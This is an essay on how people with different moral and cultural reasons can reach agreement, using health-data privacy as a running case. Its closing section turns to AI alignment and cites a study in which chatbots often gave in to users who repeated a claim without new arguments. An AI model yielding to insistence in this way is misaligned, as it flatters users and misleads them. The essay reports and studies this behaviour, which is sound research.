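Each side expects to gain 7, but averaging their beliefs and values gives an expected loss of 5. Whatever the police do, one side will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so the average is −5 and the averaged beliefs hardly matter. Adding up the two sides' gains and losses assumes that they can be measured on a single scale, which many economists doubt. Even without that assumption, one side will wish it had opposed the database.

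Mongin shows that in the standard theory of rational choice, infinitely many such cases arise whenever two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Related theorems show that an observer who follows the same theory and respects every unanimous preference must either adopt all of one person's probabilities or values, or contradict herself. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a similar impossibility, for people who leave some options unranked, to the same source.

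The calculation does not apply to the lawyer and the monk, because both want patients' records to stay closed and both expect the treaty to keep them closed. Neither would withdraw if they knew exactly what the treaty would do. But other moral agreements may only look like theirs. A devout party and a secular party might both want schools to teach comparative religion, the first because it expects the lessons to deepen children's faith and the second because it expects them to weaken it. People can tell the two kinds of agreement apart by asking whether each side would still support the policy if it knew the results.

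Mongin would not consider this test sufficient. In another version of his story, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and dislike the second, because poor people who are better off will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" feel the opposite. Each group thinks the effect it welcomes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin argues that their agreement still carries no weight, because an observer who consults their reasons finds that those reasons conflict.

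This argument is less convincing, since the bridge gives both groups what they prefer on balance and nobody will feel cheated. It also depends on opposed reasons, though Mongin calls any agreement without common reasons spurious. An observer can hold that medical secrecy both respects patients and restrains greed, but not that the loss of the old ways is both good and bad on the whole. The lawyer and the monk contradict each other about the self, but neither sees as a drawback what the other sees as a benefit.

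Another of Mongin's examples shows how unstated reasons can mislead people even when their aims don't conflict. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and neither sees the other's ball. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, with zero counting as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball assumes that the other drew a black one, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so their agreement is evidence that the number is two, which is even. They correct themselves once they hear each other's answers.

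Something similar could happen with health data. Two officials each check a different half of a file, see no names, and approve its release. But one half contains postcodes and the other contains birth dates, and combining them would identify many of the patients. This supports Habermas's view that people should examine a norm together, though the officials would only need to tell each other their reasons, not end up with the same ones.

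### Modus vivendi and the need for assurance

An agreement can also fail because people stop keeping it. Rawls's example of a modus vivendi was the truce between Catholics and Protestants after the Reformation, when neither side was strong enough to win. Either would have had reason to break the truce if the balance of power had shifted. *Fractured Pluralism* (Cíbik and Hardoš, 2025) retells Rawls's account, in which the truce became more stable as the churches gave up their ambition to dominate politics.

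The lawyer and the monk each think the health treaty is right, so it isn't a modus vivendi. People who aren't convinced that a settlement is right can also have moral reasons to keep it. Zanetti distinguishes a bargain, in which each side takes what it can get and waits for a better chance, from a moral compromise, which people accept for the sake of something like social peace. Her example is German abortion law, under which an abortion in the first three months, after compulsory counselling, is unlawful but unpunished. Liberals have to accept the time limit and the counselling, and conservatives have to accept abortions they regard as killing. Some legal scholars call the law inconsistent because it tolerates what it declares wrong. Both sides can keep such a compromise when the government changes, though they continue to regret it.

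Even people who think an agreement right may want to keep it only if others do. Philosophers call this the assurance problem. Hédoin (2023), in *In Search of a Stable Consensus*, represents it with a simple game, which fits two countries that share medical files under the treaty. The numbers show how good each result is for the first country:

| | Second country complies | Second country breaks the treaty |
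|---|---|---|
| First country complies | 3 | 0 |
| First country breaks the treaty | 2 | 1 |

Each country does best by complying if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to comply, and by breaking the treaty if it thinks the chance is lower. An agreement that both sides want can therefore fail through distrust alone.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls hoped that citizens would share ideals that made acting justly part of their own good, so that they could count on one another to do so. He later found this unrealistic, because people in a free society come to hold different ideals. In *Political Liberalism*, he relied partly on public reason to give citizens this assurance. When politicians argue about fundamental questions in terms that all citizens share, they give one another evidence that they are loyal to the same conception of justice.

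### Whether shared reasons make agreement more fragile

Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, reply that shared reasons are poor evidence of loyalty because anyone can recite them. A country that plans to break the treaty still wants the other to comply, since it then gets 2 instead of 1. So a country will promise to comply whether or not it intends to. Game theorists call such promises, which don't change the payoffs, cheap talk.

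Rawls made it harder for citizens to judge one another's commitment to the constitution when he allowed them to use religious arguments so long as they offered public reasons in due course. If an opponent of abortion cites scripture, her listeners may not know whether she accepts the constitution and is explaining her faith, or rejects it altogether. Thrasher and Vallier call this noise. They fear that small misunderstandings will spread as people copy one another's mistrust, as investors copy one another in a panic.

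They support this with experiments. In one, cooperation declined when players could talk before every round. In laboratory markets, traders kept buying assets whose underlying value had fallen to zero. But other studies find that talking helps people cooperate, especially face to face, and Thrasher and Vallier concede that the experiments on talking mostly involved small groups with little at stake. Traders who hope to resell a worthless asset are also in a very different position from citizens who want to know whether their neighbours are loyal to the constitution. The experiments make it plausible that shared reasons are fragile, but they don't show how fragile.

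Thrasher and Vallier's alternative works like a traffic light. Without one, drivers at a crossing have to read one another's intentions from headlamps, horns and eye contact. A light gives them all the same public signal, and no driver gains by ignoring it once the others follow it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. One driver may stop because she fears a fine and another because he values life, and neither needs to know the other's reason. Courts and statutes can coordinate citizens this way too. If a respected court ruled on whether a hospital had broken the treaty, each country would know how the other was likely to respond, even if their delegates never discussed the self.

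Hédoin objects that this solution depends on more common ground than it seems to. A red light helps only if each driver expects the others to read it as she does. In his view, people can form such expectations because they belong to a community with shared practices, and stability suffers if a society becomes too diverse. He also points out that Thrasher and Vallier assume some stability already exists, since they compare citizens to sailors repairing a ship at sea. Hédoin thinks this assumption leaves their account hardly better off than Rawls's.

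He is probably right that people need shared ways of reading public signals, but this requires much less than sharing the reasons for a norm. The lawyer and the monk can both understand a ruling while disagreeing about why privacy matters. The assumption of existing stability is a bigger problem between countries, because a national court usually has police and long habits of obedience behind it, while a new treaty court may have neither.

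The philosophers Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich think reasons can provide assurance after all if learning them takes effort. A Christian official who learns enough about Hinduism to defend a policy to a Hindu colleague in Hindu terms has made an effort that an impostor might avoid. Chung's *The Well-Ordered Society under Crisis* tests this idea with a model of two officials changing a constitution. One wants a just settlement, while the other may want the same or may be trying to impose his own doctrine.

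Suppose the first official values a just settlement at 2, getting her own way at 1, deadlock at 0 and subjugation at −3. On Chung's formula, she stops cooperating once the chance that her colleague is an impostor exceeds one in four. Appeals to shared reasons cannot reassure her, because impostors can make them without effort. Her colleague might reassure her by learning her doctrine, but not if impostors want power enough to learn every doctrine in the society. Presumably, honest officials must also want a just settlement enough to make the effort. Even then, the model has outcomes in which nobody expects the effort to help, so nobody makes it.

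Kogelmann and Stich concluded that diversity makes a society more stable because impostors have more doctrines to learn. Chung replies that diversity can also bring in extremists who want power badly enough to learn them all. Fryfogle likewise argues in *The Fragility of Convergence* (2018) that deep pluralism undermines the assurance that convergence theorists offer. The hope of lasting agreements is therefore a weak argument for either requiring shared reasons or leaving people free to differ. Institutions that both sides trust seem to matter more for making agreements last.

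### Leaving the reasons open

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends leaving the preamble blank. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he describes how judges and citizens often agree on a result, and perhaps on a modest principle behind it, without agreeing on a general theory. For example, people may want to protect endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, because they think ecosystems need those species, or because rare plants may yield medicines. A legislature can pass the law without choosing among these reasons. This saves time and avoids officially rejecting anyone's deepest convictions. People can also change their minds later without overturning a whole philosophy.

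Sunstein's defence does not require people to have an unstated theory. Cíbik and Hardoš criticise Rawls for treating citizens as holders of worked-out doctrines when most have only loosely connected intuitions. They report that in the 1980s, 65% of Americans favoured expanding "assistance to the poor", while 80% opposed more spending on "welfare". It would be pointless to wait for such citizens to share a philosophy before seeking agreement. But the same figures suggest that an agreement may depend on a rule's wording and disappear when someone describes the rule differently.

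Silence about reasons may also make it psychologically easier for people to agree. Spang (2017), in *Dealing with Disagreement*, argues that people have a deep emotional reluctance to compromise on moral values. If the lawyer and the monk had begun by discussing the self, they might never have reached medical records. Yet Spang also argues that a *fair* compromise requires deliberation, in which people come to understand one another's reasons and what each has at stake. Silence may therefore make it harder for them to tell whether one side has given up too much.

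An open agreement works best if it covers familiar cases in detail and provides a way to decide the others. Thrasher and Vallier (2018), in *Political Stability in the Open Society*, suggest a similar division for whole societies, in which constitutional rules stay stable while people remain free to challenge and replace ordinary laws. The treaty could specify whether a patient may sell her records and whether researchers may override her refusal, and leave questions about the dead and about smart watches to a court or a regular conference. The lawyer and the monk would still have to agree on who decides, but could probably do so without settling whether there is an enduring self.

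This division does not protect the patients' group and the ministry. If each kept its expectations to itself, one of them would come to regret the database. They need to tell each other what they think the police will do. If the patients' group then asked for a legal ban on police access, the ministry would refuse, and both would learn before building anything that they had never agreed.

Sunstein recognises that people who agree on a practice may all be wrong, and that they sometimes need a more ambitious theory to see it. Suppose every official in a country accepts that privacy should depend on rank, some out of reverence for ancestors and others because it keeps order. They can run their offices smoothly for years without comparing these reasons. But a servant who wants the same privacy as her employer has to ask why rank should matter, and she cannot get an answer from the officials because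 they have agreed not to discuss their reasons.

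## How dialogue can change the reasons themselves

If the servant got the officials to explain why privacy should depend on rank, some might stop believing their answers after saying them aloud. The trilemma leaves little room for this. Two of its options, shared values and chance, concern reasons that people already hold when they meet. Under the trilemma's first option, people can gain new reasons by arguing, but the rules they argue by stay the same. Several philosophers and sociologists think dialogue can also change what people from different cultures count as a good reason.

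### Agreement first, understanding later

Taylor separated norms from justifications so that people could agree on the norms first, but he did not want them to stop there. In the 1999 version of his Bangkok paper, he calls such an agreement the situation at the outset and gives two reasons it will remain fragile unless the parties come to understand one another's justifications. First, they have to keep working out what the norms require, which is difficult if they have no idea why the others care about them. Second, if each side privately finds the other's beliefs ridiculous, contempt and resentment will wear down their willingness to agree at all.

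Taylor's main example is Thailand. According to DeSouza's *Models of Moral Philosophy* (1998), Taylor contrasts a Western humanism centred on personal freedom and self-control with the Theravada Buddhist search for selflessness and generosity. He then describes Thai reformers who are rethinking both Buddhist philosophy and the language of rights, so that rights fit with *metta* (loving kindness) and *karuna* (compassion). The philosopher Tim Connolly mentions two Buddhist ideas that Taylor finds promising for this purpose. One is that each person is responsible for reaching her own enlightenment. The other is *ahimsa*, or non-violence, which forbids people to coerce one another.

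These ideas could help with the cases that divided the monk and the lawyer. If the monk comes to think that researchers who override a patient's refusal are coercing her, he has a Buddhist reason to care about her consent. A woman's genetic test can reveal that her sister is at risk, so the decision to share the results is not the woman's alone. The Buddhist teaching that persons exist only in dependence on others may in turn help the lawyer see why her consent is not enough. Fewer new cases will then divide the monk and the lawyer, even though neither has accepted the other's view of the self.

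Taylor's point about contempt is a plausible claim about how people behave, but there is evidence against it. Merchants have traded for centuries with people whose gods they found absurd. Understanding can also make respect harder. If the lawyer learns that some Buddhists trace illness to deeds in past lives, she may think less of their compassion.

Taylor calls the understanding he hopes for a "fusion of horizons", a phrase from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002). A horizon is everything a person can see from where she stands. She inevitably interprets other people through expectations she grew up with, but she can notice when those expectations fail. A Dutch visitor who sees Thai villagers keep out of a neighbour's quarrel may assume they are respecting his privacy. When the villagers talk about his standing in the village instead, she has to consider an idea that is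 new to her. She may then notice how much people at home also fear embarrassment, and come to see privacy as one of several ways to protect people from exposure.

DeSouza reports that the "fusion" Taylor wants is a common language in which each side can describe the other without distortion. Taylor does not mean that the two outlooks merge into one, and people who share such a language can still disagree. He thinks we can come to understand much more fairly why the Aztecs practised human sacrifice and still be glad that the practice ended.

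### Value generalization

The German sociologist Hans Joas (2008), in *Value Generalization*, gives a fuller account of how people change their reasons without giving up their traditions. He thinks people talk about values differently from the way Habermas's participants argue about norms:

- Values involve feeling. A man can explain why he loves his wife, but he does not expect his listener to fall in love with her too. Someone who explains a value likewise hopes to make it plausible, not to bring everyone to share it.
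- Counterevidence seldom shakes them. People who hear someone question a basic value often think worse of the questioner and leave the value as it was.
- People need stories to defend them. They tell of the experiences from which a commitment arose, or of what happened when others violated it.

Joas takes the term "value generalization" from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Parsons used it to describe how a society comes to state its common values in more general terms as its parts grow more different, as when church and state separate. He tended to assume that societies would do this because they needed to. Joas drops that assumption and uses the term for something that may or may not happen when people discuss their values. In this process, members of one tradition encounter a value that others have stated, such as human dignity, and reinterpret their own sources as they search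 them for ways to express it. They keep their own stories and attachments, and they don't derive the value from a principle that all sides accept.

Habermas used the same term, value generalization, for nearly the opposite process. He argued that as values become more general, people rely less on religious agreement and more on argument. Joas thinks that a restated value will have no effect if it loses its emotional hold. He also thinks value generalization is better than Rawls's overlapping consensus, which leaves the deeper layers of each doctrine unchanged.

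The Canadian writer Michael Ignatieff doubts that such efforts work. In Foreign Affairs, he discusses declarations of human rights that give more weight to piety and to obligations within the family, in the hope that Muslims and Westerners can both accept them. He argues that each side then trades away what is vital to it, and that the resulting consensus is "bland and unconvincing". This is a real danger whenever people look for wording that nobody will mind, but it is smaller if they also admit uncomfortable facts about their own history. Joas quotes an example, a preamble that the Polish journalist Stefan Wilkanowicz proposed for a European constitution in 2003. It draws on Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Greek philosophy, Roman law and humanism, but it also acknowledges that Europeans often betrayed these values and spread evil as well as good to other continents.

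Joas mentions a case studied by the sociologist Hella Dietz, in which Polish Marxists who opposed Stalinism and progressive Catholics slowly changed how they saw themselves and each other, until both saw human rights as their common denominator. But both groups were Polish and faced the same government. Taylor's favourite example, the spread of non-violent resistance, is a better test because it crossed continents and religions.

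### From Gandhi to Martin Luther King

The exchange took more than sixty years:

1. As a law student in London around 1890, Mohandas Gandhi read the New Testament. He recalls in his autobiography that Jesus's teaching not to resist evil delighted him and reminded him of a Gujarati poem about giving a good meal in return for a bowl of water. A foreign text had drawn his attention to something in his own tradition.
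2. In South Africa, he read the Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy's Christian case against violence. From 1906, he led Indians there in open and peaceful disobedience to a law that made them register with the authorities.
3. He defended this method from Indian sources. *Ahimsa* had been above all a discipline for ascetics, and he made it a way of conducting politics. He also reinterpreted the *Bhagavad Gita*, a Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna urges a warrior to fight, as an allegory of the struggle within each person. Other Hindu nationalists drew the opposite lesson from the same text.
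4. Black American Christians took an interest. The theologian Howard Thurman visited Gandhi in 1936. Martin Luther King, as a student, had come to believe that turning the other cheek worked between individuals but not between races or nations. In *Stride Toward Freedom* (1958), he writes that reading Gandhi changed his mind.
5. In 1955 and 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused for over a year to ride the city's segregated buses. King, who led them, preached from the Sermon on the Mount. He later wrote that Christ had supplied the spirit of the protest and Gandhi the method.

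King remained a Christian but came to read the teaching of Jesus differently, and Gandhi had already read the *Gita* differently under Christian influence. Each found a stronger reason against violence in his own tradition than he had seen before. This fits Joas's description well, including in the part that stories and personal example played. Taylor adds that the nonviolent method has since become available to people everywhere, and that it was used in the Philippines in the 1980s and in Prague in 1989.

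The case has limits as evidence. In his own summary, King credited Gandhi with a method, so the two men may have shared a technique more than a reason, though King also changed his mind about how widely love could be applied. Their traditions were not wholly separate, since Gandhi had trained in London. It is also easy to pick out a success in hindsight, and most people who read foreign scriptures do not start a movement.

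### Building common ground and loosening the rules

Evanoff thinks that people can construct common ground by talking, and he offers a reason why they might want to. Human beings could live in far more ways than any one society has room for, so each culture develops some human abilities and neglects others. People from another culture may have developed abilities that one's own has neglected. Evanoff thinks the positions people bring to a dialogue probably cannot be harmonised. He instead adopts Benhabib's idea of "moral transformation", in which the participants change and positions emerge that nobody held at the start.

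Evanoff's dialogue follows two principles. Under the principle of inclusion, everyone a decision will affect takes part, and any of them left out need not regard the result as binding. Under the principle of exclusion, people it will not affect stay out, to prevent meddling. A norm is then "universal" only for the group that made it. Officials who ration privacy by rank could exploit the second principle by telling foreign critics that the matter does not affect them. Evanoff would still let foreigners express solidarity with the servants, but ideally only with the servants' agreement, which the servants may be afraid to give.

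In *Public Deliberation* (1996), the American philosopher James Bohman argues for loosening the standard by which people judge one another's reasons. He calls public reason singular if everyone has to use one norm of reasonableness, as he thinks Rawls and Habermas require, and plural if people can agree for different reasons, all of them open to public examination. He was concerned with conflicts over the standards themselves. Suppose a mining company wants to dig up a hill that an indigenous people holds sacred. If a court accepts only reasons about jobs, safety and the price of land, it has favoured the company before anyone speaks. Bohman recommends what he calls moral compromise, in which both sides change their view of the framework enough to keep deliberating together. The court might begin to treat a people's history with a place as relevant, and the elders might agree to explain in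 public some things they usually keep private.

Bohman asks only that the two sides keep cooperating in the same public process, whereas Habermas asks them to end up with the same reasons. Somebody still has to decide which reasons are open enough to examination, and a revelation that only the elders may interpret might not qualify. The parties must also be able to bear the delay while they talk. If the company can dig while the discussion continues, it has no need to compromise.

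### Whether this is a fourth option

Habermas could say that his theory already covers mutual learning. The preface to *Multiculturalism* (1994) summarises his view that nobody can adequately understand what equal rights mean for women or cultural minorities until members of these groups have explained in public which differences matter. Citizens also use such discussions to decide which traditions to continue.

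He also has a stronger argument. Gandhi learned something from Tolstoy, whereas a villager who converts because soldiers have burned his temple has learned nothing about religion. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask whether anyone used threats, lied or kept others from speaking, all of which Habermas's rules of argument forbid. So anyone who calls a change of mind "learning" seems to rely on the first option, and still has to justify its rules to people who reject them.

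Taylor's best answer appears in his reply to DeSouza. He is willing to grant that someone who claims to be right but shuts out objections contradicts himself. But this need not trouble a revolutionary who refuses to argue with class enemies, because a classless society matters more to him than consistency in debate. Taylor thinks every outlook includes some group of people with whom one has to reason. The revolutionary's group is smaller than Habermas's, while some defenders of animals want to take account of creatures that cannot argue. Nobody can settle who belongs in the group without views about human good and what people owe one another. If Taylor is right, people have to learn from one another whom to include and can't derive it from the rules of debate.

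Taylor then needs another way to distinguish learning from surrender. Ospina Muñoz (2017), in *Las condiciones para el consenso, la visión de Charles Taylor*, explains that Taylor relies on *ad hominem* argument, meaning an argument that starts from what a particular person already believes, not a personal attack. Taylor compares moral correction to taking a second look at something puzzling. We trust the second look because we know what was wrong with the first. Likewise, a change of view is a gain if the person can identify the mistake it removed. King, for example, could explain why he had thought that love worked only between individuals, and what Gandhi's campaigns had shown him.

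However, people may also describe a change as correcting a mistake when pressure produced it. A girl whose boarding school taught her to be ashamed of her grandparents' religion may sincerely describe leaving it that way. To find out whether she is right, we would have to ask what the school did to pupils who disagreed. We therefore still need Habermas's questions, but as a check on the result rather than a condition for starting. Gandhi and King learned through books, sermons and example without first agreeing on any rules, but anyone who claims that they learned, and were not merely swayed, needs some standard of fair influence.

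That standard can be much weaker than Habermas's principle (U), since it only has to rule out force, deceit and enforced silence. The monk can support it because of *ahimsa* and the lawyer because of autonomy, though the revolutionary may have no reason of his own to accept it. It would be unfair to call it one culture's standard if people in many cultures have their own reasons to accept it.

The trilemma is therefore not exhaustive. It assumes that matching reasons come from only one source and that this source doesn't change, but a real exchange can combine all three. King came across Gandhi's ideas partly by chance, through a sermon he happened to hear. He already valued love of one's enemies, and he weighed what he read by ordinary standards of evidence. The objections to each option are somewhat weaker when the sources are combined. If the monk and the lawyer agreed only by chance,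 they seemed to have nothing to say to the government that wanted to sell health records. If they have learned from each other, they can tell its ministers what each of them used to believe and what changed their minds, and the ministers can compare this with their own experience.

### Whether people who learn from each other end up alike

This kind of dialogue raises the worry about uniformity again. Whenever two people widen their horizons to include each other's ideas, they differ in one fewer way. If everyone keeps doing this with everyone else, all of humanity might eventually reason in one common moral language and differ only in a few local stories.

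Defenders of mutual learning can point out that it also creates differences. After Gandhi, Hindus had a new disagreement about what the *Gita* teaches. After King, Black Americans argued about whether non-violence was noble or submissive. Evanoff likewise expects cultures to become more different in some ways as they become more integrated in others. He thinks they need to converge only as far as their common problems require. A person can learn a second moral vocabulary without forgetting her first.

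The comparison with languages also supports the critics, though. Small languages tend to die out when all their speakers learn a larger one and nobody else learns theirs. If Thais must learn to talk about autonomy while the Dutch never need to understand the concept of face, after a few generations face may survive only as a word that grandparents use. Learning seems most likely to end in uniformity when it goes only one way.

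### Who revises and who is pressed to

In *"Asian Values" and Global Human Rights*, the political theorist Fred Dallmayr (2002) insists that cultures must learn from each other. He criticises Donnelly for expecting China to learn from the West's culture of human rights while showing little interest in learning from China. As an example of what Westerners might learn, he cites the philosopher Henry Rosemont's observation that early Confucians had no words for "autonomy", "choice" or "rights", but had a great deal to say about how to live well in one's roles and relationships. Dallmayr also distinguishes a message from the people who bring it, as with Christianity, which claimed to bring good news but reached the Americas with Spanish soldiers.

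Even a friendly exchange can be lopsided. In *Communicative prerequisites for diversity*, Sine Just (2004) retells a story from a Danish leaflet on cultural encounters. An Iranian refugee seeking legal advice would not shake a female adviser's hand. When she asked what he had mumbled, he explained that his religion did not allow him to touch women he did not know, and that he meant the refusal as respect. Just treats this as a success because both turned out to value respect and neither had to give up a custom. But he needed her help, and he had to explain himself and ask whether it was all right, while nobody asked her why Danes shake hands. In another story from the leaflet, an employee called Sewki pleased a customer by helping them in Arabic, but Sewki's superior told him to speak Danish.

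Advice on how to persuade can also be lopsided. According to the Carnegie Council, Taylor advised advocates of rights such as gender equality not to present them as a radical break with the past, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. The advice is sensible if the tradition contains support for equality. If it contains little, advocates who follow the advice are hiding what they think, and women who want a clean break may have to wait while others search for a suitable text.

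Three signs suggest that someone has revised her reasons freely: she could have refused without losing her livelihood, she keeps the new reason after the pressure has gone, and the stronger party has changed something too. None of these is conclusive. A pupil may revise her reasons freely while her teacher changes nothing, because the pupil was simply wrong. But when all three signs are missing, as when a poor country signs a trade agreement to keep its exports, there is little basis for saying that anyone has learned.

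Critics of dialogue can reply that powerful people seldom listen until they have to. The Montgomery boycott was a form of pressure as well as an appeal to conscience. It cost the bus company money, and the city ended segregation on its buses only after the Supreme Court ruled against it. King would probably have waited a long time for a conversation free of all pressure. The strongest answer on Habermas's side is that pressure can make people talk but cannot show them who is right. The servant may have to stop work before the officials will tell her why rank should matter. They may then give her the same privacy as her employer just so that she will cook for them again. In that case, she will find out whether they have changed their minds when they no longer need a cook.

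## Whose values an AI system should reflect

The servant might also ask a chatbot whether her employer may read her letters. The same model answers her employer, the monk, the lawyer and many other people. More than a billion people use such systems each month, according to *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026). If the model tells her that everyone has a right to privacy, it contradicts the older Thai view that privacy depends on rank. If it tells her that rank matters, it supports her employer. If it refuses to answer, that also helps her employer, who can keep reading the letters.

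The model's developers have to settle on some answer before they know who will ask, and they usually do so late in training. They can pay people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to give the kind they prefer, or they can write down principles and have a model judge answers by them. Either way, someone has chosen the raters or the principles. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) points out that more data about how people behave would not remove this choice, because people can be wrong about what is right and developers would still have to decide whose behaviour to include.

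### Gabriel's three proposals

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, looks for principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair. He considers three sources for them: human rights, the choices people would make if they didn't know their own position in society, and voting. He does not want developers to look for the one true moral theory and build it into machines, because even if they found it, they could not convince everyone else and would be imposing it on people who disagreed.

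Human rights appeal to him because a global overlapping consensus may support them, which in terms of the trilemma is agreement for different reasons. He cites justifications of human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and he welcomes the differences between them. He prefers global principles to each country's own because controlling a territory does not by itself give a government the right to decide how people use AI. Human rights principles would help the servant, since the Universal Declaration protects people's correspondence from arbitrary interference. But they would not settle whether the model should advise her to complain, leave or hide her letters.

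Gabriel notes that nearly everyone accepts rights not to be harmed, but that these only rule out certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, and it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

Gabriel also considers the ethical codes that companies, governments and other bodies have published for AI. A survey of 84 such documents found that they converged on five principles, including privacy. But the documents differed about what the principles meant, why they mattered and to whom they applied, so the agreement may have been about little more than wording. Few of the documents came from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia. Gabriel treats disagreement about meaning as a problem and disagreement about reasons as harmless. The two are harder to separate than this suggests,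 because people who value privacy for different reasons will often disagree about what it requires in a new case.

Rawls's veil of ignorance, which hides people's own place and worldview from them, is a shared procedure. Gabriel expects people who choose principles for AI behind it to ask for safe systems, opportunities for human control and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst off. They would want human control partly because they value their own autonomy. The monk could object that the veil hides his beliefs but not the lawyer's. The best reply is that all people, whatever they believe, have a life to lead and a reason not to let a machine run it. The monk could probably accept this claim, which is weaker than the Kantian one.

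Voting belongs to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's views into one decision. Voting is also a shared procedure, but it combines people's verdicts, not the reasons for them. People who accept the result may have no reason in common except that the count was fair. Gabriel lists several obstacles, starting with the fact that people's preferences are often inconsistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others also proved that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that looks mild. In addition, someone has to decide beforehand whose views count. Gabriel is more hopeful about votes that follow public discussion, which brings the proposal closer to Habermas, though he leaves open whether individuals or states should vote.

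In 2020 he thought that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature. He also warned against tying AI too closely to the morality of the present, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices without noticing.

### What rankings and written principles leave out

Suppose the monk and the lawyer both work as raters. They compare two answers to a question about a patient's records, and both prefer the one that keeps the records private. The developers receive two identical votes and can't tell from them that one rater was thinking of greed and the other of autonomy.

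Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make this a general criticism of preference data in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A ranking shows that someone prefers A to B, but not why, so we can't tell from it whether the preference reflects a considered conviction, an addiction or a response to social pressure. It also makes moral disputes look like differences in taste. If one group ranks free speech above the removal of harmful posts and another group does the reverse, the data omit the arguments that might have persuaded either group.

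Leading AI companies also write their principles down, Anthropic in what it calls a constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues think that text alone has a similar weakness. In their example, a model is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing would help her learn, and explaining the ideas would do some of both. Being helpful could mean any of these, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data.

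Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give an example with an actual constitution in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They had Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each point in a conversation in which a parent described a child who refused to take Ritalin. At one point the model picked a principle that favours the answer "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security". The wording closely follows the Universal Declaration, so Anthropic had put something like Gabriel's first proposal into practice. But the principle hardly helps anyone decide what to tell the parent.

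Principles written by the public have also been vague. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic let the public write principles for an AI, and the resulting statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Nearly anyone can agree to the second, because it doesn't specify what the right thing is. A company could answer part of the criticism by writing a longer document that explains when each principle applies and what it is for. But the company would then have to give reasons, and people could ask whose reasons they were.

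Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record values together with what justifies them and how they relate to one another. For example, a model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. They compare such a model to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. They admit the approach is still mostly theoretical.

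A grammar of values may still favour some traditions. One version they recommend counts something as a value only if people see it as part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. Hongladarom defends privacy as a means and holds that all values are tools, so his reason might not count as a value, while the lawyer's would. They could add another format for him, since they describe several ways to define a value. But somebody would first have to notice that he was missing, and the data would not include his reasons.

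### Recurring values and visible disagreement

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They reject the assumption that people everywhere agree on what flourishing is. They suggest that developers base their systems on values that recur in many cultures, which is the trilemma's second option, shared values. These values are safety of body and mind, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life, and taking part in a moral community.

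They concede that not everyone accepts even these values, and that some traditions rank them below collective stability or the authority of institutions. When values conflict outright, designers have to choose, and many people will find the result "somewhere between non-optimal and actually harmful". This admission is more candid than presenting a list of values as neutral, but they still cannot answer the complaint of the servant's employer from premises he shares.

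Laukkonen and colleagues propose spreading the choice among many people. Communities could adapt AI systems to their own values, and several institutions would oversee the systems, so that no single company's outlook prevailed everywhere. This raises the question of who speaks for a community. If officials set up the chatbot for the servant's town, it may tell her that rank matters. Laukkonen and colleagues also want individual users to have a choice, so she could switch systems. This protects her, but only by putting her choice above her community's, which is a liberal answer to the question in dispute.

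*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that training on human approval teaches chatbots to agree with whoever is speaking. The monk then gets Buddhist answers and the lawyer gets Kantian ones. The chatbot seems to represent many outlooks across all its users, but neither the monk nor the lawyer hears an objection. A chatbot should instead make clear that a view is one among several, point out where reasonable people disagree, and change its position only when given a reason, not because the user insists.

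To test for this, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 short exchanges in which a user makes a debatable claim and then repeats it more forcefully without any new argument. Three coders judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to all 198 exchanges and GPT-4o's replies to 100 of them. They marked each reply on each of the three behaviours and multiplied the marks, so a reply that lacked any one behaviour scored 0 and a perfect reply scored 1. A model could earn the third mark by holding its position and explaining why.

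| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position made for a reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models did best when facts could settle the claim and worst on questions about personal relationships and working life. The users in these exchanges were unusually pushy, and AI companies have since released much stronger models. The figures for how often the models gave in are more likely to be too high than too low, because the coders counted doubtful cases as giving in, although Vishwarupe and colleagues call the figures a lower bound.

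They also ask whose idea of a good reason the coders applied, and they suggest reporting scores under several standards. A strict coder might accept only published evidence, while a more permissive one might also accept personal experience or indigenous tradition. The court in Bohman's mining dispute faced the same difficulty when it had to decide whether a hill's sacredness was the kind of reason it could consider.

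A model that pointed out disagreement would be better for the servant than the officials are. It could tell her that some people in her country think privacy depends on rank and that others reject this, and it could give each side's reasons. She could then judge those reasons for herself.

### The Habermas Machine

Developers who want people to settle such questions themselves need to find out what those people can agree on. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this purpose and named it after Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it handles a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

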